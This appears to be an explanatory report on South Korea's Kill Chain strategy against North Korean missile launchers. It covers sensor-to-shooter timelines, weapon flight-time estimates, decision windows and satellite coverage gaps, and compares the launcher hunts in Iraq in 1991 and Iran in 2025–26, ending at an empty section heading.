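# Sensor-to-shooter timelines and automated decision support for Korean time-sensitive strikes

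## The plan to strike North Korean launchers before they fire

Kill Chain is South Korea's plan to find North Korean missiles and destroy them when a launch seems imminent. Its targets include command posts and support sites, but the hardest to hit are the vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles (transporter-erector-launchers, or TELs). A launcher can come out of a tunnel, fire and drive off, so the plan depends on sensor-to-shooter time, which runs from when a sensor first detects a target to when a weapon hits it. South Korea has been buying satellites, drones and faster missiles to shorten that time, and its military has been developing AI software to sort the incoming images for decision-makers. The United States would fight alongside the South and has long supplied much of its intelligence on the North.

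### The peninsula and the missiles

The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 ended in an armistice, and no peace treaty has followed. In April, the senior US officer in Korea told the US Senate that the two Koreas live in "a state of Armistice, not peace" (Brunson, 2026, *Statement of General Xavier T. Brunson*). A demilitarised zone (DMZ) four kilometres wide divides them. Seoul lies roughly 50 kilometres south of it, and about half of all South Koreans live in or around the capital, so the South has little room to absorb an attack. North Korea extends from the zone for some 300 kilometres in the west and 500 in the north-east, and most of this land is mountainous, which gives the North a large area in which to hide launchers.

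South Korea would find it harder to locate North Korean launchers than to reach them. Bowers and Hiim (2021) note in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* that South Korea's Hyunmoo-2 ballistic missiles can reach most of the North even from the southern tip of the South. But North Korea has dug thousands of hardened underground shelters, and when Bowers and Hiim wrote, South Korea's own aircraft and satellites could not watch the whole country around the clock. Seoul planned to close that gap with radar satellites to be deployed between 2023 and 2025.

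Nobody outside North Korea knows how many launchers it has. US government estimates from 2017 gave about 100 for short-range missiles and 50 for medium-range ones, and South Korean lawmakers spoke in 2016 of as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Those figures now look low. According to *KTSSMing Them Softly*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Kim Jong Un presided in August 2024 over the delivery to front-line units of 250 launchers for nuclear-capable short-range missiles, enough to carry about 1,000 missiles at once. The ceremony does not prove that North Korea has enough missiles to fill the launchers, but planners in Seoul could hardly assume that it doesn't. Bowers and Hiim argue that South Korea would probably have to target all the missiles because an observer can seldom tell which ones carry nuclear warheads.

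The arsenal is also spreading to new platforms. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) counts 16 ballistic missile launches by 12 October 2026, compared with six in all of 2025, and cruise missile tests on seven occasions. Some of the cruise missiles came from destroyers and, if North Korean accounts are right, from a submarine. Hunting launch vehicles on land does not counter missiles fired at sea. The longer-range missiles can reach Japan, and Arms Control Wonk interprets North Korean doctrine as calling for nuclear strikes on US forces in both South Korea and Japan at the start of a war. Brunson ranks North Korea's long-range fires as the top threat in his theatre.

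### From sensor to shooter

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work between detection and strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planners can study a bridge or a bunker for months and schedule the attack, which the manual calls deliberate targeting. A launcher on a road usually calls for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during operations. It is also a time-sensitive target, which means it needs an immediate response. A target qualifies if it is valuable and fleeting or if it poses, or will soon pose, a danger to friendly forces, and a loaded launcher meets both conditions.

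Suppose a radar satellite detects a long vehicle outside a tunnel. In this *find* step, the staff have only an object that may deserve a closer look. To *fix* it, they use other sensors to identify the vehicle, determine its exact location, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. They then *track* it, keeping it in view until they know the effect of the strike. If the vehicle goes under a bridge and the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again and may also have to find it again.

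In the *target* step, people choose a weapon and decide whether to use it. They check the proposed strike against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of places that forces must not hit. They also estimate the harm to civilians and make sure that no friendly aircraft or unit is in the way. All this can take a long time, according to the manual. In the *engage* step, the unit has to receive the order, understand it and fire, while identification of the target continues in case something changes. Finally, the staff *assess* the result. A confirmed miss can justify a second shot, but the manual says that first-look damage reports are not generally a basis for recommending another attack. This is a problem for strikes on launchers, because a launcher may have fired or left by the time better evidence arrives.

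The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out nearly all of them. According to the manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging require much labour and many decisions. Better satellites therefore shorten only part of the sequence. To speed up the rest, the doctrine advises commanders to settle as many decisions as possible beforehand and to tell subordinates how much risk they will accept. The manual suggests that in a major war a commander may accept more risk to civilians to destroy weapons of mass destruction quickly, whereas a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination. A first strike under Kill Chain would not fit either case well, because it would target such weapons before a war had begun.

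### Kill Chain and Kill Web

The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *Defense White Paper 2022* describes Kill Chain as an offensive system that detects nuclear and missile targets, including mobile launchers, and eliminates them before launch "if there are clear indicators of their intended use". Bowers and Hiim write that the ministry revealed the plan in 2012, while *South Korea's Revitalized "Three-Axis" System*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), dates the announcement to early 2013. Kill Chain was paired from the start with Korea Air and Missile Defense, a layered network of radars and interceptors for missiles already in the air. After North Korea's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016, the ministry added Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to attack the North's leaders and headquarters once the North has struck. The three make up the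 "three-axis" system. Kill Chain and missile defence are meant to persuade North Korea that an attack would fail, and the retaliation plan is meant to persuade it that the punishment would outweigh any gain. Kill Chain originally allowed thirty minutes from detection to destruction.

The plan has outlived several changes of government. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in, who was seeking talks with the North, combined Kill Chain and the retaliation plan under a blander name, the "Strategic Strike System". But Bowers and Hiim found that planned spending on these capabilities rose from $7.12 billion for 2016–20 to $27.86 billion for 2020–24. The old names were back by the 2022 white paper. The National Assembly has just approved a record defence budget of 72.66 trillion won (about $55 billion) for 2027 (Park, 2026, *Seoul passes record $55B defense budget amid North Korea threats, OPCON push*). In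 October President Lee Jae Myung watched the first test of a South Korean hypersonic glide vehicle, a manoeuvring weapon. *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall* (Honrada, 2026) describes the weapon as part of Seoul's drive for faster conventional strikes.

The white paper distinguishes two kinds of attack. "Disruption" means hitting the fixed sites that support missile operations, to reduce the number of missiles North Korea can fire, delay them or make them less accurate. "Destruction" means hitting the missiles and launchers themselves. Disruption is less urgent because its targets, such as fuel depots and command posts, don't move. The ministry also wants systems that cause little or no blast damage, such as electronic warfare aircraft and bombs that black out a power grid.

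In March 2023 the ministry gave these methods a larger role under the name "Kill Web". An official quoted in The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* explained that Kill Chain runs in one direction, stage by stage, while a web lets field officers change their initial target as the situation changes. The military would also use cyber operations and jamming to try to prevent launches. The official presented the web as a better way of carrying out Kill Chain rather than a replacement for it. The ability to change targets should help when a track is lost or a launcher turns out to be a decoy. It also shifts some decisions to field officers, but the announcement did not say which ones.

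Some South Korean specialists object to calling any part of this plan "preemptive." Arms Control Wonk reported that South Korea had built nine concrete blockhouses at three sites, 60 to 90 kilometres from the DMZ, with room for 304 KTSSM short-range missiles. The blockhouses are above ground and close together, and by the blog's calculation one ten-kiloton warhead would almost certainly destroy all three at a site. The blog concluded that Seoul most likely means to fire the missiles before the North can hit them. Shin Seung-ki, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, objected that the missiles are for use after deterrence has failed, and that South Korea does not consider them preemptive strike weapons.

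The KTSSM's vulnerable blockhouses are good evidence that Seoul plans to fire the missile early, but weaker and inconclusive evidence that it plans to fire first. Bowers and Hiim describe the first version as a weapon against artillery and rocket launchers in tunnels near the DMZ, and Seoul could fire it at these targets in the first minutes of a war that the North had started. The white paper is a better guide to Kill Chain as a whole, and in it the ministry plainly provides for destroying missiles before launch.

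### Before launch, after launch and in flight

A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack. Kill Chain's strike on a loaded launcher is preemptive, and it is the only way to prevent the first missile launch. It also requires the strongest evidence, because the North has so far only prepared to attack. CFR reports that military experts generally accept such a strike as lawful only under certain conditions, the first being clear proof that a North Korean attack is imminent. The force must also be proportionate, which is hard to judge before the North has attacked.

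A preventive strike targets a less immediate threat, such as a missile factory or a launcher parked in its shelter during a quiet period. The attacker has plenty of time, but the legal case is much weaker. The white paper's requirement for clear indicators rules out such strikes, at least in principle. The distinction matters much less once a war is under way, because a loaded launcher is then an ordinary military target whether or not its crew is about to fire. Much of the work of finding and striking launchers under Kill Chain might well take place during a war.

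Striking a launcher after it has fired is too late to stop the first missile, but the crew may have more. Bowers and Hiim count preventing follow-up attacks among Kill Chain's purposes. The launch reveals the launcher's position, and the ministry wants early-warning satellites that can identify launch points so that its own strikes follow faster. South Korean forces then have from the launch until the vehicle reaches cover to hit it. Intent is easier to judge after a launch if the missile was heading for South Korea rather than open sea, and a government already under attack does not have to argue that an attack is imminent.

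Interception leaves the least time. Bowers and Hiim calculate that defenders have less than six minutes if radars detect a short-range missile only at launch. CFR regards missile defence as mostly free of international legal constraints. However, Park (2026), in *South Korea’s missile defense push raises new questions over wartime stocks*, notes that the defence depends on whether Seoul can field and replace enough interceptors under sustained attack while its arms makers also fill foreign orders. The main military argument for striking launchers is that destroying one prevents all its later launches, while an interceptor can stop one missile at best.

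South Korea's retaliation plan responds to an attack that has already happened, targeting the people who ordered it and the headquarters that ran it, so there is much less pressure to strike within minutes. The legal objections remain, and CFR considers this the most controversial of the three axes because the targets could include unarmed party officials.

### The governments and commands involved

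South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung since June 2025, is commander-in-chief. He wants better relations with the North, but his first defence white paper will still label the North Korean regime and military as enemies, according to Hwang (2026) in *Why Lee is keeping North Korea’s ‘enemy’ label despite his peace push*. The South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff direct the country's forces during the armistice. The Strategic Command reports to them and was founded on Armed Forces Day in October 2024 to run the three-axis system, according to Naval News' *South Korea’s Hyunmoo-V Ballistic Missile and Joint Strike Ship*.

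Combined Forces Command (CFC) is the joint US and South Korean headquarters that would direct a war. A US general will lead it until South Korea takes over the wartime role. US Forces Korea commands the American troops stationed in South Korea. The UN Command, a US-led body with 18 other member states, enforces the armistice. Brunson heads all three, so he is responsible both for keeping the armistice and for being ready to fight if it fails. Japan has no defence treaty with South Korea, but it hosts US bases within North Korean range, and Brunson wants Japan, South Korea and the US to share more information about the missiles that threaten them all.

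## How long a launcher is exposed and how fast weapons arrive

### The launcher's cycle

A launcher is hardest to hit inside its shelter and easiest to hit when it stands still in the open with its missile raised. Bowers and Hiim quote the analyst Herbert Kemp's description of the launch cycle, in which the launcher moves to a firing position, fires, reloads or changes position, and then drives off to collect more missiles. A strike meant to stop the first missile has to land after the launcher leaves its shelter and before the missile ignites. In that time the crew drives to the firing point, parks, steadies the vehicle, and raises and checks the missile. After firing, the crew drives for cover.

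Set-up time depends mostly on the type of fuel. According to AFP's *Solid-fuel ICBM?* (2024), crews typically have to load a liquid-fuelled missile with fuel and an oxidiser before they can fire it, whereas manufacturers cast solid fuel into the missile's body when they build it. Han Kwon-hee, of the Korea Association of Defence Industry Studies, told AFP that the fuelling period gives South Korea time to find and strike the missile, and that Kill Chain depends on this. He said crews can deploy solid-fuel missiles "almost instantly". Solid fuel does remove the fuelling delay, but crews still need time to bring the vehicle out, reach usable ground and raise the missile.

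North Korea has extended solid fuel to its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It tested a large solid-fuel motor in December 2022, and *North Korea's latest weapons test aims to undermine kill chain system* (Jung, 2022) quoted analysts who expected quicker launches that would be harder to detect. The first solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18, flew four months later. By October 2024, at least four Hwasong-18 launchers stood at what state media called a "strategic missile base" on "combat duty", according to 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?*. The North had also paraded twelve launchers for the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-17 in February 2023, so exposure time probably varies considerably between units.

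The Hwasong-18 travels in a canister, a sealed tube that protects it from dust, damp and knocks, so the crew can take it over rougher roads and has less to inspect on arrival. The canister also hides its contents. 38 North says some canisters in North Korean parades may have been mock-ups, and a satellite would also have trouble telling a loaded canister from an empty one.

Putting a launcher on a train changes its travel time more than its set-up time. In September 2021 North Korea fired short-range missiles from a converted boxcar. *What is the Significance of North Korea's Rail-mobile Ballistic Missile Launcher?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a train with a diesel locomotive, a crew car and a launch car holding two solid-fuel missiles under a folding roof. With the roof shut, the launch car looks much like ordinary freight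 stock. Nine tunnels lie within five kilometres of the firing point on the same line, two of them more than a kilometre long. At an assumed 30 kilometres an hour, the train could reach any of them within ten minutes. But it can fire only from the track, and perhaps only from good track, because the test took place on a section with concrete sleepers and deep ballast, which are uncommon in North Korea. CSIS cautions that the train may have been a prototype.

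The test followed a routine that CSIS has often observed in North Korean missile units. They move to a surveyed site 6 to 12 hours before launch, and they prefer cloudy days. If South Korea detects the move, it could have far more time to prepare a response than the set-up alone would allow. However, a unit can wait under cover near its firing point, and a wartime crew does not have to follow the timetable of a test.

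Firing from just outside a tunnel would remove most of the drive. The crew would roll out, raise the missile, fire and reverse back in, though how quickly they could do this is a guess. North Korea has suitable places. CSIS reports that builders of railway tunnels there often added sidings or spurs leading to large shelters, at least until the late 1990s. But tunnel entrances don't move, so South Korea can map them, aim weapons at them and watch them in advance. Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote in 2023 that North Korea appears to be using vehicles, submarines and trains to make the signs of a launch harder to read.

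### Published estimates of exposure

In January 2018, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the best-known estimate in minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying that the United States had once expected to see signs of a coming launch tens of minutes ahead, perhaps even an hour, but might now get only "a dozen minutes or so". Bowers and Hiim give a firmer version, in which he says North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about twelve minutes. Selva was speaking of ICBMs, and he attributed the shorter warning to new vehicles that he called mobile erectors. With the older launchers, crews raised the missile, fuelled it and made other preparations at the firing point. With the new ones, they brought out a missile already prepared, drove it to a round concrete pad and raised it.

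Selva's twelve-minute figure measures how long the United States could expect to see preparations. A launcher may be outside for longer if nobody sees it drive. Selva gave the figure five years before North Korea first flew a solid-fuel ICBM, so it did not depend on ICBMs using solid fuel. Applying it to short-range missiles is a fair extrapolation because the solid-fuel types are smaller and need no fuelling, so their crews are unlikely to be slower.

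Later writers have described the trend without offering a comparable number, so any figure below twelve minutes is an assumption. In *3축체계의 발전 방향* ("Directions for developing the three-axis system"), 차 and 양 (2023), two analysts at the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, argued that a strike within thirty minutes will no longer be fast enough once North Korea brings solid-fuel ballistic missiles into service.

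### The thirty-minute budget

South Korea designed Kill Chain for slower launches. During questioning of the prime minister in the National Assembly in November 2013, the government disclosed that it allowed thirty minutes from detecting an imminent launch to destroying the launcher. CFR reports a target of under thirty minutes for detection, identification, decision and strike, and says the defence ministry expected to have all the necessary equipment by the mid-2020s. Thirty minutes was therefore a goal for a force South Korea had yet to build. 차 and 양 also give about thirty minutes as the usual time from detection to strike, but their footnote cites a 2003 American magazine article, which is poor evidence of what South Korean units can do.

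A breakdown often repeated in South Korea allots one minute to detection, one to identification, three to the decision and twenty-five to the strike. Its origin is unclear, and neither CFR nor Bowers and Hiim give it, so it is best treated as illustrative. The South Korean military divides Kill Chain into the same four steps, according to 양 (2022) in *북한 핵･WMD대응을 위한 국방전략* ("Defence strategy for responding to North Korean nuclear weapons and WMD").

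On these numbers, getting a weapon to the target takes five-sixths of the time and deciding takes a tenth. In twenty-five minutes, a cruise missile flying at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers about 435 kilometres, enough to reach most of North Korea from south of the DMZ. If the launcher is exposed for only twelve minutes and the first three steps still take five minutes, the weapon has seven minutes to arrive, and the same missile covers about 120 kilometres. South Korea then has to use faster weapons, keep them closer or find the launcher sooner.

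### How long weapons take to arrive

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a short time and then follows an arc, much like a thrown ball. A simple estimate of its flight time ignores air resistance and the curve of the earth, and treats the missile as leaving the ground at full speed and at 45 degrees. If *v* is that speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), the range *R* is *v*²/*g* and the flight time is √2 × *v*/*g*. Combining the two removes the speed:

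flight time = √(2*R*/*g*)

For a target 200 kilometres away, the calculated flight time is 202 seconds, or about 3.4 minutes. A subsonic cruise missile flying at an assumed 280 to 300 metres a second takes 11 to 12 minutes to cover the same distance.

The published figures are somewhat longer than the formula gives, mainly because a real missile needs time to gather speed.

| Distance | Formula | Published figure |
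|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 3.4 min | none |
| 300 km | 4.1 min | about 5 min (양) |
| 500 km | 5.3 min | about 6 min (Bowers and Hiim) |
| 1,000 km | 7.5 min | about 9 min (양) |

Some of North Korea's newer missiles fly lower than the standard arc. *A Study on the Countermeasures of Iskander* (Kim and Shin, 2019) describes short-range missiles that fly 270 to 420 kilometres at a height of 40 to 50 kilometres. On the 45-degree arc, a missile with a range of 400 kilometres would climb to 100 kilometres and take 4.8 minutes. In the same idealised model, an arc that peaks at 50 kilometres lasts 3.4 minutes whatever the range. The real difference in flight time is probably smaller, because a low-flying missile spends more of its flight in air that slows it down.

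For Seoul, these figures mean a few minutes' warning at best. A missile fired from 150 kilometres away would arrive in about three minutes by the formula and perhaps four in practice, and one fired from 500 kilometres away in about six. Tokyo is roughly 1,300 kilometres from Pyongyang, which suggests a flight of about ten minutes, and western Japan is closer. According to Yang, in *What is the Source of Shared Information*, South Korea's military typically detects a missile 30 seconds to a minute after launch, so the warning is shorter than the flight.

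The same delay affects a strike on a launcher that has just fired. Suppose South Korea detects the launch after 40 seconds and immediately fires a ballistic missile from 200 kilometres away. The weapon lands about four minutes after the North Korean launch. A crew that left at once and averaged 30 kilometres an hour would be two kilometres away by then. To hit the launcher, South Korea would need a sensor that followed the vehicle and a weapon that could change course, unless the crew was slow to leave.

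### The decision window

A strike before launch can succeed only if

exposure > detection + identification + decision + weapon flight

Exposure here means the time from when a launcher appears to when it fires. The decision window, the time left for judgement, is the exposure minus the time taken by detection, identification and weapon flight. The table below gives this window for three exposures and three weapons, using illustrative inputs. The 30-minute exposure is South Korea's original budget, the 12-minute one is Selva's figure, applied here to any type of launcher, and the 5-minute one is an assumption. Detection and identification take one minute each, as in the often-repeated breakdown. The two missiles start 200 kilometres from the target. The bomb is released from an aircraft 30 kilometres away and averages 250 metres a second.

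| Exposure | Ballistic missile (3.4 min) | Cruise missile (11.5 min) | Bomb from a nearby aircraft (2 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 24.6 min left | 16.5 min left | 26 min left |
| 12 min | 6.6 min left | 1.5 min too late | 8 min left |
| 5 min | 0.4 min too late | 8.5 min too late | 1 min left |

If a launcher is exposed for thirty minutes, any of the weapons can reach it in time, and commanders could take several times the three minutes allotted for their decision. They could ask for a second image or wait to see whether the crew raises the missile.

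If the launcher is exposed for twelve minutes, a cruise missile cannot reach it in time. A ballistic missile can, provided someone gives the order by about 8 minutes 36 seconds. The staff identify the vehicle at minute two, so between those two times people must complete the whole *target* step, from choosing a weapon to approving its use. They must also judge whether the crew means to attack, which they cannot tell from the vehicle's identity alone.

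If a launcher is exposed for five minutes, only the aircraft is fast enough, and it leaves one minute for all the other work. No one could do that work in a minute, so a strike would depend on decisions commanders had made before the launcher appeared.

The table overstates the attacker's window because it leaves out the time a unit needs to receive the order and fire, and because it uses the formula's flight time, which is a little too short. It also assumes identification takes one minute, which is optimistic when the object may be a decoy or an ordinary lorry. If identification takes five minutes, the ballistic missile's window at twelve minutes of exposure shrinks from 6.6 minutes to 2.6, less than the three minutes the breakdown allows for the decision. Faster identification could therefore add as much time for judgement as a faster weapon could, provided it were just as accurate.

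### Gaps in coverage

These timelines assume that a sensor is looking at the right place as the launcher comes out. If a satellite or aircraft instead looks once every 30 minutes, and the crew comes out at a random moment and stays exposed for 12 minutes, the chance of a look during the exposure is 12/30, or 40 per cent. For a five-minute exposure, it is 17 per cent.

Many of those sightings would come too late. If South Korea fires a ballistic missile from 200 kilometres away and takes three minutes to decide, it needs to see the launcher at least 8.4 minutes before the launcher fires. The sensor therefore has to look during the first 3.6 minutes of a 12-minute exposure. The chance of a sighting in time for a successful strike is 12 per cent, less than a third of the 40 per cent chance of finding the launcher at all. To be sure of a usable sighting every time, South Korea would need a look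 at least every 3.6 minutes.

Satellite coverage used to be far thinner than this example assumes. Kim (2016), in *A study on measure of North Korea's nuclear terror threat*, noted that South Korea's satellite then photographed the North twice a day, too seldom to follow launchers in real time. Two passes a day would catch a 12-minute exposure less than 2 per cent of the time. South Korea has since launched military radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud and at night. A hypothetical pass every two hours would still catch such a launcher only one time in ten. Continuous tracking needs many more satellites, or aircraft and drones that can keep watch for long periods.

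The assumption of random timing also favours South Korea. Selva described the North as "very disciplined" about hiding its activities when a US spy satellite passed overhead. A crew that knows the schedule can easily fit a twelve-minute exposure into a thirty-minute gap between satellite passes. The number of launchers adds to the difficulty. In 2022 양 put the North's total at about 200 and judged that South Korea, acting alone, could not watch several dozen at the same time.

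### Ways to gain time

An aircraft already over North Korea can strike sooner because its weapon has less distance to travel. In December 2019 the South Korean air force released a video in which an undetected F-35 stealth fighter bombs a ballistic missile about to launch. Bowers and Hiim think the F-35 will probably be able to loiter over the North unseen. A fighter waiting on the ground is likely to arrive too late. The Asia Business Daily's *8-Minute Standby Team Scrambles on Emergency Order* describes South Korean air defence crews who must take off within eight minutes of an alert. An aircraft that took off at the eight-minute limit and flew 150 kilometres at 300 metres a second would arrive more than sixteen minutes after the alert.

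Keeping an aircraft overhead gains time with less loss of certainty about the target than any other method, because the pilot can take another look and hold fire until late in the sequence. But commanders have to send armed aircraft into North Korean airspace before they know whether any launcher will come out. If the North detects the aircraft, it may take them for the start of an attack.

Bowers and Hiim also warn that keeping aircraft on constant alert wears out both aircraft and crews and could leave the force less ready in the end. They estimate that South Korea could fire 86 Taurus cruise missiles from its F-15K fighters in a first strike, with 73 per cent of its 59 aircraft available and carrying two missiles each. That is about one missile for every three of the 250 launchers that Kim Jong Un displayed in 2024. *킬체인의 공격단계에서 공군력의 역할과 발전방향에 관한 연구* (조, 김 and colleagues, 2024), a South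 Korean study of air power in Kill Chain, concludes that the plan needs an adequate fleet of crewed fighters working together with drones.

Ground-launched missiles are easier to keep ready, and South Korea stores some in the fixed bunkers that Arms Control Wonk described. A loaded ballistic missile with its target data prepared can leave soon after the order. But during a flight of 3.4 minutes, a launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves 1.7 kilometres. Unless the missile can take new instructions in flight, it may hit the place where the launcher was, along with anyone there. Commanders can save more time by approving certain strikes in advance, but they do so without seeing the particular vehicle and its surroundings or knowing what the state of the crisis will be.

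Better links between sensors and weapons would save time at every step. According to 차 and 양, the South Korean army, navy and air force each run their strike systems separately, so if one fails, another takes over only after a delay. They expect the Kill Web to connect many sensors and weapons in parallel and cut the whole process from tens of minutes to a few minutes. This forecast depends on South Korea acquiring far more sensors and weapons and on the United States sharing intelligence in close to real time. The links would not add any evidence of what a launcher crew intends.

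South Korea could also attack earlier in the cycle, by hitting bases, crews, roads or tunnel entrances. Selva doubted that the United States could locate every North Korean missile, but he was confident of reaching most of the infrastructure behind them. He gave the example of a sergeant responsible for launching a missile who is killed in his barracks. Such targets stay put, so the minutes matter much less. But the earlier the strike, the weaker the evidence that an attack is coming. A launcher leaving its base may be on an exercise, and the 2021 train launch was a test that North Korea said it had held without notice. Selva spoke of looking for intent in the North's rhetoric and provocations, and in the deployment of its whole missile force for launch, which is much more evidence than the movement of one launcher.

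Blocking the routes may not gain much time either. CSIS notes that during the Korean War the UN Command's air forces controlled the sky and attacked North Korea's railways persistently, but never shut the network down for long. Blocking a tunnel might trap a launcher for hours, but South Korea would have to choose the right tunnel and would start the war by striking it, possibly when the crew inside had no order to fire.

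## What launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran achieved

The US and its allies hunted Iraqi launchers in 1991, but their aircraft may not have destroyed a single mobile one. Israel hunted Iranian launchers in June 2025 and again, with the US, from 28 February 2026. Aircraft destroyed many of them, but estimates of the 2026 losses differ by more than a factor of two.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq fired 40 Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War, according to GulfLINK (1996), a US military archive. One hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, according to *Scud War, Round Two* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, or about 29 for every missile Iraq fired.

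American commanders announced that these flights had knocked out 30 fixed and 16 mobile launchers. Iraq said the coalition had not hit one. Time later reported that no evidence disproved Iraq's claim, and that a Pentagon spokesman had conceded that the damage was "less than we previously thought". UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, although some launchers may have been hit without leaving proof.

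A pilot who saw a Scud rise knew where the launcher was, but it soon left. The Pentagon calculated that a launcher could be five miles (eight kilometres) away within ten minutes. Since the crew could have driven in any direction, an aircraft arriving then might have to search a circle of 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres). The area grows with the square of the delay, so if the launcher moved at the same speed, the circle would cover about 50 square kilometres after five minutes and about eight after two.

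Roads would narrow the search, but SOF News' *Desert Storm* describes crews who camouflaged their launchers, often moved them at night, and used sophisticated decoys to draw aircraft away. US and British commandos on the ground did better at finding launchers. By one general's account, they came across nine under a bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway.

The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day in the remaining 33, and the Pentagon attributed the drop to the hunt. That is plausible, because a crew that has to hide can't fire as often. But Iraq could also have been saving missiles, as could Iran in 2026.

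### Iran in June 2025

Israel chose when its 12-day war with Iran began. At about 3 a.m. on 13 June, some 200 fighters started attacking more than 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). The attack killed the commander of Iran's missile force and several of his subordinates. ProPublica reports that about 70 commandos already inside Iran fired drones and missiles at selected air defence batteries and missile launchers, in an attack that Israel's Mossad intelligence service had planned for more than a year. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025) judges that Iran fired back far less than it had intended because Israel had destroyed or damaged so many launchers and silos.

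Israel then kept armed drones over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war. FPRI says they found and struck many launchers, some shortly before launch. By the fourth day, Israel said it had struck 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025). That implies a pre-war fleet of about 360.

Israeli media later put the total at 150 to 200 launchers. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, judges from military videos that most of these launchers still had their missiles aboard, and estimates that Israel destroyed 100 to 150 missiles before launch. The Israeli military chose which videos to publish, so they may overstate the share of launchers that were loaded.

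Israel said it hit 20 missiles before launch on the night of 15–16 June, when Iran launched about 65. If both counts are right, Israel stopped just under a quarter of the missiles Iran tried to fire that night. It used 50 aircraft and controlled the air over Tehran. During the war, Iran's fire fell from 120 missiles on the second day to 22 on the last, and its salvos shrank from 40 or more missiles to five or fewer.

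*Race to the Bottom*, from Fabian Hoffmann's newsletter on missile warfare, calls Israel's air campaign against Iran arguably the first to hit enemy launchers successfully at scale. Israel might still have done better. Binnie (2025), in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions*, notes that it initially left some known missile bases alone while striking less urgent targets.

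### Iran in 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, and the main fighting lasted about 40 days. *Joint Air Campaigns* (Mohan, 2026) reports that they had air superiority over much of Iran and that AI had a growing role in planning and execution. The Israeli air force claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported. Israeli officials first put the share destroyed at 60 per cent. A week later, after heavy bombing, they put it at about two-thirds, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Together, the claims imply that Iran started with roughly 450 to 500 launchers.

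US intelligence agencies were less optimistic. In early April they judged that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues. Israeli officials told CNN that only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. By early May the US estimate had risen to about 70 per cent, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

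| Date in 2026 | Estimate by | Launchers | Launchers sealed in tunnels | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Israel | About two-thirds destroyed | Probably counted as lost | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational | Counted as lost | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | United States | About 50% intact | Counted as surviving, at least in part | Britzky and colleagues |
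| Early May | United States | About 70% retained | Iran had reopened most sites | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The gap in April came largely from how each side counted buried launchers. Israel left out launchers behind collapsed tunnel entrances because they could not fire. The US included them because Iran might dig them out, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*. If this was the only difference, about half of Iran's launchers had been destroyed, a fifth to a quarter could fire, and the rest were intact but trapped.

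Digging out buried launchers does not fully explain the rise from 50 to 70 per cent, because the US total already included them. The April figure may have left some out, or Iran may have repaired or built launchers in the meantime. Analysts may also have found that some apparent kills were not real. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) cites reports that some of the destroyed launchers were decoys. If Iran kept 70 per cent of 450 to 500 launchers, its net loss was about 150 at most, half of what Israel had claimed.

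The May estimate is probably the better guide to lasting damage because analysts had more time and satellite images. However, it comes from a leaked account of a classified assessment, and the White House rejected it. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a Substack essay citing the Washington Post, reports that a CIA assessment gave a similar figure of about 75 per cent.

Later reports suggest that Iran recovered further. On 8 June Israel's Channel 13 reported that Iran had dug its missile force out of the tunnels and restored it. In October Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel, cited an Israeli broadcaster as saying that Iran had almost as many launchers as before the war. This is the most recent launcher estimate, but the sourcing is weak. US officials said in November that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite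 war, US intelligence says*. That range does not cover launchers, and Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* that the officials had low confidence in it.

### Before firing, after firing and underground

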